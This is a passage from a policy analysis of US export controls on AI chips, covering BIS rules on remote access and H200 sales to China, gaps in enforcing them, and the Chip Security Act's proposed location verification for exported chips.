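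Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new country license if the exporter meets reporting requirements. There is a good argument for this exception. Large American cloud companies with data centers abroad have assets and executives within reach of American courts, and licensing each of their shipments would take officials' time away from less familiar buyers.

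But the exception makes BIS rely on reports about the chips instead of reviewing the sale. Prosecutors' allegations against the co-founder of Super Micro, an American manufacturer, also suggest that American nationality does not guarantee compliance. The exception depends on who receives the chips, so Super Micro's nationality would not have exempted a sale to Company-1. A buyer with an American parent would qualify, but BIS would need to be sure that the parent was genuine.

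### Renting chips that never move

A Chinese company that cannot get a license to buy a chip can still use one without smuggling it, by renting computing power over the internet from a data center in another country, such as Malaysia. For years, this was legal. BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

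Suppose that Lakeside, the hypothetical Chinese cloud company, gives up on importing 1,000 H200s and rents the same number from a Malaysian data center. An officer visits and finds that all 125 servers are there, genuine, running, and unmoved since delivery. The officer could return unannounced every month, open every machine, and correctly find the same thing, but Lakeside would still have the computing power that the export rules were meant to deny it.

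The November rule addresses this with a second license requirement, which applies to data centers in any country. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case. The exception for American companies is written for the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company could still need a license to serve Chinese customers at this scale.

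BIS set the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Lakeside's 1,000 rented chips would exceed it. BIS adds together data centers that are linked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a single system over several buildings.

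A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. Chips split up this way would be poorly suited to training one large model, which needs fast links between its chips. The split would matter less for running many copies of a finished model, since each copy can run separately.

The rule also covers changes after delivery. If a data center operator buys chips to serve Malaysian customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license at that point. Operators that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

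To check compliance, an officer has to find out who the customers are, who owns them and how much they use. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including their indirect owners, but China has restricted foreign access to the company registers that would help identify those owners. An operator may rent to a Singaporean firm without knowing that its real parent is in Shenzhen.

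The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers or posts to social media users. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same security threat. But an inspector looking at the machines could not tell if a customer had switched from recommending products to training a language model.

### Doubts about enforcement

The legal basis for acting against existing data centers is open to challenge. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier arrangements with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". An operator that followed the 2009 and 2014 opinions has an obvious defense if BIS now treats its old contracts as suspect. BIS may also change the threshold, as it is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

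BIS must also show what an exporter knew. Under the export rules, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a company cannot protect itself by refusing to look at the evidence. The company can still say that it asked its customer the right questions and received false answers. Super Micro similarly says that its own employees misled it.

It is also unclear whether BIS has enough staff to enforce the rule. It has had very few officers in Southeast Asia, and Congress had not yet approved its latest request for more when the rule took effect. BIS now has to review license applications for five more countries, read the reports on exempt American companies, and examine the customer lists of data centers anywhere in the world. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, questions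 both the agency's capacity to enforce the rule and its choice of countries. Smugglers can move to a country not on the list, and the secretary could add that country only after BIS noticed the shift.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to enforce a rule that other agencies wrote. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Senior backing may help BIS when a foreign government objects, but its staff will have to interpret other agencies' definitions.

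But BIS has more leverage over a working data center than over a front company like Company-1, which can close once the servers are gone. A data center operator has a building, long contracts and a need for newer chips every few years, so losing access to American suppliers could ruin its business. That gives many operators a reason to apply for a license even if they doubt an inspector would catch them. Their applications would also give BIS a list of foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, which it could not compile by inspecting servers.

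## The January 2026 rule allowing H200 chip sales to China

Since January 15, 2026, American companies have been able to get licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar AI chips to buyers in China. BIS learns from the application who the buyer is and where the chips will go, which it did not know about the servers that Company-1 allegedly smuggled. The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military use, which is much harder to check.

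### What the rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume denial of applications to export H200 chips to China, but it now reviews them case by case if the exporter supplies a list of certifications. The rule carried out a policy President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

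To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's figures are roughly 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS names, is just under both limits, and Nvidia's newer B200 is well over them. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip to fit the limits, as it did with the H800 and H20.

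The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still applies a presumption of denial if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data center in Malaysia, if the chips would ship from a third country, or if a buyer in China wants to transfer them to someone else there.

The rule also caps exports of each product to China at half the amount the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in total processing performance, and counts American sales from the product's launch to the date of the application. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, put the initial allowance at up to 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. IAPS expected the allowance to grow by 150,000 a quarter at first, as American sales continued. It equated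 900,000 chips to about two years of Chinese production, but the estimates it cites range from 227,400 to 606,400 comparable chips a year, so the figure could be anywhere from one and a half to four years.

### Who can check each condition

| Condition | Where someone can check it | Who is in a position to know |
|---|---|---|
| The chips perform as the application states | In the United States, before shipment | An independent laboratory |
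| Exports stay within half of American sales | On paper | The exporter |
| American customers do not wait longer for chips | On paper | The exporter and its customers |
| The sale takes no factory capacity from American customers | On paper | The exporter and the chip factories |
| The buyer is not a military or blacklisted company | On paper, or by a visit before BIS decides | The exporter and US officials |
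| The site is physically secure | On paper at first, then only inside China | The buyer, or a visiting officer |
| The buyer screens its cloud customers | On paper at first, then only inside China | The buyer |
| No military or blacklisted party uses the chips remotely | Only inside China | Someone with the buyer's usage records |
| The buyer does not pass on trained models without permission | Mostly inside China | The buyer |

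The laboratory test is the most reliable of these checks. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and own no part of any company involved in the sale. It picks a representative sample from every shipment and confirms the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason. The test shows that the exporter is not shipping a better chip than BIS approved. It could also have helped inspectors later if the laboratory had to record serial numbers and file them with the license, but the rule does not require this.

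The exporter's promises about American supply are weaker. An American company whose order arrives late has a reason to complain to BIS, as IAPS points out, but a chip factory has no reason to report how it divides its capacity among customers. Visits to China would not help verify either promise.

The exporter relies on the buyer for information about compliance with the conditions on use. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it finds out who is renting its computing power (its "know your customer" procedures). The exporter also gives BIS a list of intended remote users who are in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is based in one of them. A buyer that rents out computing power must not let military or blacklisted parties use the chips or any algorithm trained on them. It also needs BIS's permission to transfer a trained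 model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to anyone the license does not name.

If Lakeside, the hypothetical cloud company, bought 1,000 H200s under this rule, an officer could inspect its locks and guards in an hour. The officer could also ask how Lakeside had screened ten recent customers, which would expose a company that had no screening. The list of remote users would be less useful, because it shows who Lakeside expected to serve when it applied, and a cloud company's customers change every day.

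The condition on model weights is unusual because BIS could spot some violations from Washington. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Read literally, the condition would forbid a cloud company from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s unless BIS agreed. BIS can see that a company has published a model but would have trouble proving which chips it was trained on.

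### No required visits

The rule does not require visits after shipment, inventories of the chips or regular reports from the buyer. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using "any methods it deems appropriate". This wording allows BIS to request end-use checks but does not commit it to making any.

Individual licenses may go further, but BIS does not publish them. The best evidence of what they contain comes from Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. Two House committees interviewed him under oath on December 2, 2026, and released the transcript five days later (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). Evans (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* that Teter could not recall whether the licenses required follow-up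 inspections. Teter had helped to work out the terms and would probably have remembered a demanding inspection schedule, so the licenses may well not have contained one.

BIS had the capacity to require visits. It expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year, and it approved 174 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024. Even if it granted every application, it could visit every buyer once, provided that MOFCOM agreed. Checking a few large customers is also much easier than searching through 1.79 million exports, as BIS's analysts have to do.

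### How the buyers shaped the conditions

Nvidia, BIS and the Chinese buyers were still bargaining over the terms after the rule took effect. In February 2026 the US government was ready to license sales to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but Nvidia had not accepted the customer-screening requirement as drafted, according to The Standard's *Nvidias AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*. Nvidia denied that screening was the obstacle and said that, as an intermediary, it could not accept conditions on its customers' behalf. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told a congressional hearing that month that the terms were detailed and not negotiable (Lahiri 2026, *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls*).

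Teter's testimony suggests a good deal of negotiation. Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Teter a draft of the security conditions around early 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter showed the draft to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their edits, and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with US agencies. The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary, but Evans gives a similar account from the transcript.

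Consulting buyers about the conditions is reasonable, since conditions that no buyer accepts would produce no sales and nothing to inspect. But buyers also have a reason to oppose any that would expose them. One reported proposal from Nvidia would have applied some of the screening only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold, and said that more detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. If the proposal referred to purchases of computing time, a customer could have rented about 46,000 H200s for a year, at roughly $2.50 an hour each, before reaching the threshold, which is far more than a military institute would need.

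### The government's case for selling

BIS presents the sales as good for national security. It says the conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities and to protect supply for American customers. The performance limits and the cap contribute most to these aims, and BIS can enforce both without entering China. Teter testified that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had pushed for the licenses because he believed the older chip could help Nvidia compete with Huawei in China.

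Licensed sales also help with verification, because BIS can compare what an officer finds with a known buyer's written promise. Large Chinese technology companies also have more to lose than front companies do.

This argument works only if BIS examines buyers carefully before approving them, and some evidence suggests that it did not. A New York Times investigation, summarized in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), reported that BIS cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to the blacklisted investment firm Wise Road, to assemble H200 servers. A pre-license check is well suited to finding an empty office. If the report is right, BIS may have skipped the check or approved the firm despite the result, although the firm could also have moved out after a visit.

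Kessler also pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Some approvals went ahead over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's (2026) account of the same investigation, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

### The critics' case

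IAPS considers the conditions sound but says BIS has "almost zero leverage" to enforce them after the chips leave the United States. The H200 cannot be disabled remotely. BIS can threaten to refuse future sales, but a buyer that has received hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction may not need more. IAPS also argues that BIS may not detect violations, because it would have to monitor Chinese companies' digital activity closely and the rule gives it no legal means to do so.

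IAPS was probably too pessimistic about BIS's leverage at first, because the chips arrived in small batches and a company waiting for the rest of its order had a reason to comply. BIS could also threaten to add a company to the Entity List, but it seems very unlikely to do so to one as large as Tencent during the trade truce, over a violation it could not prove. IAPS's argument about detection is much stronger, and shipping in small batches does not address it.

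Members of both parties in Congress have objected to how BIS chose the buyers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration "did not carefully vet and reject H200 license applications", as quoted in Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, used a power under the export control law to publish the license records in November. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the records included approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and requests by Nvidia to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

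Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list, although some approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The list does not by itself prohibit exports. The exporter has to certify that the buyer is not a "military end user" under the export rules, which is a separate test. BIS could therefore approve Tencent without breaking its own rule, but its officers would then be checking that the chips had reached a company the Pentagon considers military.

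Teter told the committees that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use New Matrix and Maginfra, another reported front company, to facilitate their purchases. When asked about reports that the two might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. This makes some sense if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, because moving a chip from one Chinese company to another does not change that total. However, the rule also bars military users, and BIS still presumes denial for transfers inside China. Most of the promises about use would be pointless if such transfers did not matter.

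### Army work in a civilian data center

Under military-civil fusion, the Chinese army can use a data center it does not own by working through a university, state laboratory or software contractor that rents computing power like any other customer. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires organizations to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. A company that made its promise to the exporter in good faith might later have to break it and be barred from telling an inspector.

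A small share of a large data center's time provides a lot of computing. If Lakeside gave the army 1 percent of a year's time on its 1,000 H200s, the army would get as much computing as from ten chips running all year. Lakeside could provide this by running army jobs on every chip for less than four days. An officer who visited during those days would see nothing unusual. Power meters would not help, because training a model to find ships in satellite photographs uses electricity in the same way as training one to find crops. Only usage records and the software itself could show the difference, and an ordinary end-use check does not audit either.

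American chips have reached Chinese military institutes before. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported finding 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, nearly all of them designed by American companies. In January 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons, had obtained Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, despite being on the Entity List since 1997. A year later, Reuters found tender documents showing that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a blacklisted university with close military ties, had bought six Nvidia A100s to train a deep-learning model in May 2023, months after the A100 began to require a license.

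These cases show that military institutes wanted American chips and that being blacklisted did not stop them from buying small numbers, but none shows military work running in a licensed commercial data center. The institutes bought the chips, often through resellers, and researchers found the purchases in procurement records. An institute that rents computing time from a cloud company does not have to post a procurement notice for chips, so a search of those records would often miss the rental.

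A physical count can also do little against small diversions. Suppose Tencent received 150,000 chips and six went missing, as many as Harbin bought. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the missing chips, an officer would need to check about 59,000 serial numbers. If 100 were missing, the officer would need to check about 4,400. Companies may not notice losses of this size either. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter indicated that a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2025 might not have looked like a sign of smuggling.

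### Replies to the military argument

Teter had long seen reports that China's military wanted Nvidia's chips, but told the committees that there was little evidence of military use at scale. Nvidia benefits from this view, but the public record supports it, since the known purchases were small. But large-scale use would most likely happen through rented computing, which nobody has been able to inspect.

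Huang argued in a 2025 television interview that China's military would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. The risk of a cutoff is a good reason not to build a weapon around the H200, but it matters less for training a model, because the military could train it on American chips and then run it on Chinese ones. The Harbin purchase was for training and came after Washington had cut off the supply.

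A defender of the sales could also say that the army will get the computing it needs anyway, from smuggled chips, Huawei's chips or data centers abroad. This is convincing for small projects, since refusing Tencent a license will not prevent a project that needs only six chips. It is less convincing for work that needs thousands of linked chips for months, which smugglers find harder to supply and a large licensed data center could provide. BIS therefore has the most reason to worry about military projects that need a large share of a data center. These projects are also the most likely to leave traces that inspectors could find if they had access to usage records.

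### Licenses and deliveries by late 2026

Over about six months, BIS approved licenses for 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to send to China. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Far fewer chips reached China than were approved, although some reports described all 879,868 as sold.

In February 2026 the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Kessler spoke of "minimal exports", quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August 19 ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

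For its third quarter, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). IAPS's estimate of tariff revenue from the sales implies that each chip sold for about $30,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, or 9 percent of the number approved. The true number is probably lower if Nvidia sold some of the chips with other equipment. Teter called the number of H200s shipped relatively small.

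China's own restrictions help explain the gap. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing grants the required import licenses case by case and that most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware reports in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that those chips can go to Hong Kong, but that the city lacks the electricity to run them. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 100,000 H200s would need about 125 megawatts, not counting cooling.

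Beijing's limits could make American inspections easier, because the Hong Kong authorities have not restricted visits in the past. But unpowered servers in a warehouse are the kind that Company-1 allegedly replaced with replicas, so an officer in Hong Kong would need to test a few of them.

### Has anyone checked a delivered chip?

No check on an H200 in China has become public. Meeks said Teter did not know of any checks on the chips after shipment, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). Evans reports more narrowly that Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China and had not started any. BIS rarely announces individual checks and could have visited a buyer without telling Nvidia.

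Nvidia sometimes inspects equipment outside China. Teter testified that in October 2025 a company team could not complete a physical check at a site in Malaysia, and that this led to an order to block sales to Megaspeed. While ByteDance and Tencent were waiting for more chips, a similar rule for China could have barred further shipments until someone had seen the last batch. Nvidia and BIS lost most of that leverage when the shipments stopped.

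BIS still has time to ask for visits. If the reported limit of 180 days from shipment still applies, the deadline falls roughly between mid-January and mid-February 2027 for the chips that reached ByteDance and Tencent last summer, and in the spring for the last shipments.

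## The Chip Security Act and chips that report their location

Congress may soon order the Commerce Department to track exported AI chips by methods other than official visits. The Chip Security Act would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, which is a way to show that they have not been diverted to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The best-known method is location verification, in which a chip's replies to a server at a known place provide evidence of where the chip is operating. This requires a network connection instead of a visit, so it doesn't have to be scheduled with MOFCOM.

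### What the bill would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised text in June as an addition to the House's annual defense bill. It covers chips and computers for AI data centers. Within a year of enactment, the secretary of commerce would have to require a mechanism for any of them going to a foreign country. The text lists four kinds:

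- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that controls the chips or another party the secretary considers reliable
- location checks by a trusted server, using software or firmware
- anything else that the secretary decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

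Under the bill, Commerce could rely on audits alone, so chips might not have to report their location. Because the text lets the rules vary by region and by company, Commerce could also require location checks in Malaysia but accept written statements from American cloud companies.

If the president signed this version at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report with recommendations by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. Stronger mechanisms could follow a further review, perhaps as late as 2030. The secretary could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice, on grounds including an undue burden on American competitiveness.

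The bill does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes, a kill switch, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. But it does not prohibit Commerce from requiring them, because it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

The requirements have become looser since 2025. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require the mechanisms. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website extended this to a year and changed chips "outfitted with" a mechanism to chips "secured by" one, which fits audits and paperwork better. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a critic who claims no legal expertise, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The June text made two more changes. Commerce had been obliged to require the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", but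 now had to do so only as far as its own recommendations supported. The March text also required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, while under the June text the final rule "may include" such a requirement. This second change could matter a great deal, because a missing response may be the first sign that a chip has been smuggled.

Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, and that Commerce is allowed but not required to keep a record of each chip's location and user. Both criticisms seem right. A location check is much less useful if BIS has no record of where the chip should be.

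### From a committee vote to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3.

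Five days later, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text the two chambers had negotiated. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

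The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defense bill on December 9, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The Chip Security Act was therefore close to passing but not yet law. Its final terms may differ from Huizenga's June text. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act, according to a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

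Support for tracking chips goes well beyond the bill's sponsors. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, an AI entrepreneur, proposed adding geolocation to chip firmware in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security. Dorsey, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, endorsed the bill in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), arguing that "we have no idea where they go". Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in favor of the bill in June 2026. They acknowledged that they would benefit, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's summary of an NBC report (*美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026).

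### Turning a reply into a distance

Location verification relies on the fact that a signal takes time to travel. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a version that uses features already built into advanced AI chips. A check works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret cryptographic key and keeps a matching public key. The public key can check the chip's signature but cannot produce it.
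2. A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to confirm that this chip signed this number.
5. The server works out the greatest distance a signal could have covered in that time.

The signature alone is better evidence than a serial number on a label. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants prepared non-working replicas for an inspector, and such replicas could not produce a signature.

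Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel in each direction, so:

greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server, but it could be in the next room, because indirect cable routes, network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign all delay the reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the maximum distance. The server can send many messages and use the fastest reply, which helps with temporary congestion but not with an indirect cable route. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't reliably show that it is far away.

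Several servers can narrow the area. Suppose two servers are 1,000 kilometers apart and each gets a reply in 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometers of both, so it must be where two circles of that radius overlap, a strip about 200 kilometers wide and 660 kilometers long. Each circle covers about 1.1 million square kilometers, but the overlap is only about 90,000. A third server to one side could rule out part of the strip.

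For smuggling cases, BIS doesn't need a street address. It mostly needs to know whether the chip could be in China, and the difficulty of that depends on how close the server is to the border. These distances are approximate and leave out disputed islands:

| Server location | Distance to the nearest Chinese province | Reply time that would rule out mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | under 19.5 milliseconds |
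| Bangkok | 830 km | under 8.3 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 140 km | under 1.4 milliseconds |
| Hong Kong | 25 km | under 0.25 milliseconds |

Kuala Lumpur is about 310 kilometers from Singapore, so a perfect network would return a reply in 3.1 milliseconds. If the real network takes twice as long, the radius grows to 620 kilometers, which still easily excludes China. Bangkok is about 1,420 kilometers from Singapore, so the same doubling gives a radius of 2,840 kilometers, which includes much of southern China. A server in Bangkok would solve this. In Hanoi, even a local server might not be enough, because ordinary network delays could use up the 1.4 milliseconds. In Hong Kong, it would be even harder to tell a local chip from one just across the boundary in Shenzhen.

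Smugglers with enough skill and money can defeat the measurement, so Avellar and Grunewald propose using it as a first check, followed by closer inspection when something looks wrong.

### A prototype, an optional product and the cost

Avellar and Grunewald report that a location-reporting prototype, which they call "rudimentary", already works on Nvidia's H100. The method would probably also work on the H200, which belongs to the same generation of chips. The prototype is strong evidence that the idea is possible, but checking tens of thousands of chips in many countries would be much harder than a demonstration with cooperative operators. Many data centers keep their AI servers off the public internet, and their operators would have to let the messages through.

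In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Using it is voluntary, and Nvidia presents it as a tool for data center operators to monitor their equipment. The location feature was to appear first on Blackwell chips, which BIS has not opened to sale in China. Reuters reported at the time that Nvidia was looking at options for older generations, which would include the H200.

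Smugglers have no reason to install voluntary software, but more importantly, BIS could learn little from a chip that doesn't use it. Suppose exporters send 100,000 chips to one country and smugglers take 2,000 of them on to China. If the legitimate owners turn the software on for 60 percent of the remaining 98,000, then 39,200 legally held chips don't respond, along with the 2,000 smuggled ones. Fewer than 5 percent of the chips that don't respond are smuggled. If the law requires replies and 98 percent of the legally held chips give them, only 1,960 of those chips don't respond, and about half of all the chips that don't respond are smuggled. BIS would then have a much better list of buyers to visit than the one its analysts now assemble from spreadsheets.

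This assumes that someone tells BIS which chips are not reporting their location, so the change from a mandatory to an optional reporting rule is worrying. If only Nvidia had the list of those chips, it would have to decide whether to report its own customers.

The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. The higher annual figure is about 0.5% of the $2.4 billion in licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter of 2026. Under their plan, the chipmakers would build the network, so BIS would not have to pay for it.

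BIS would still need staff to carry out the bill. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the work would require ten employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate does not separately budget for officers to follow up on missing chips abroad, so BIS would presumably need to find those officers elsewhere.

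### Chips in boxes and chips for rent

A chip cannot respond to a location check until someone installs it, switches it on and connects it to a network. The checks therefore cannot locate a chip while it is on a ship or in a warehouse, when a smuggler has the best opportunity to repack it. Landmark servers would not have detected the repacking that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

The checks could still have alerted BIS in that case before the December 2025 visit. If the buyer had needed to show within 90 days that the servers it received that spring were running in Southeast Asia, BIS would have had a reason to ask questions by August. BIS could then have refused further licenses or asked suppliers to stop shipping until it had answers. The buyer might have said it was waiting for electricity, which is a common and often true explanation, but it would have had to show which building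 needed power.

Location checks would be of little use against smugglers unless BIS set a deadline of this kind. Without one, an owner could claim for months that a chip wasn't reporting its location because it was still in storage. The deadline would need some flexibility, because data centers sometimes fall behind schedule.

BIS also can't tell from a chip's location who is using it or why. If Lakeside rents chips in Malaysia, BIS still needs the operator's customer records to find out, just as it would after a physical visit.

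### Smuggled chips and licensed chips

A chip that a buyer declared for Malaysia should never be in China, so a location check can reveal a violation without identifying the Chinese user. If BIS has licensed an H200 for Tencent, finding the chip in China is expected, and BIS has to check whether it is in the right building and whether the Chinese army has access to it. The building is much harder to confirm than the country, and measuring distance cannot show who has access.

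Huizenga's June text concentrates on smuggling. The mechanism must help verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", which the text defines as a country. If Tencent passed a chip to a military institute across town, the chip would stay in the same country, so a mechanism that missed the transfer might still satisfy the law. Commerce could go further under its other powers, for example by making location reports a condition of each license.

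Those reports would be hard to use without servers inside China, because servers elsewhere would be too far away to locate a chip precisely. Seoul is about 950 kilometers from Beijing and 870 from Shanghai. If a chip in Beijing replied to a server in Seoul in 14 milliseconds, its owner could show only that it was within 1,400 kilometers of Seoul, an area that includes Shanghai and Vladivostok, Russia. Servers in Tokyo, Taipei and Hong Kong would reduce the area somewhat, but connections across China's border are often slow.

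A server in Beijing could locate chips much more precisely. A chip in the same city might reply in 2 milliseconds, which would put it within 200 kilometers of the server, while a chip in Harbin, more than 1,000 kilometers away, would take over 10 milliseconds. The server could also contact all of Tencent's 150,000 chips in a day. An officer reading serial numbers could check only a sample and would probably not notice if six chips were missing.

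Even then, six chips that stopped reporting might not attract attention. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, Tencent would replace about 675 of its 150,000 chips a year. Six stolen chips would pass for ordinary replacements unless someone checked what happened to the broken ones. And if the military institute were 20 kilometers away, moving the chips there would change the signal's round-trip time by about 0.2 milliseconds, too little to notice.

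Chinese authorities would also have to tolerate a network in their cities that exists to give the US government evidence about Chinese companies. They seem unlikely to accept this more readily than unannounced visits. Location checks therefore avoid the need for Chinese consent mainly when the chips should not be in China at all.

### Objections from the industry

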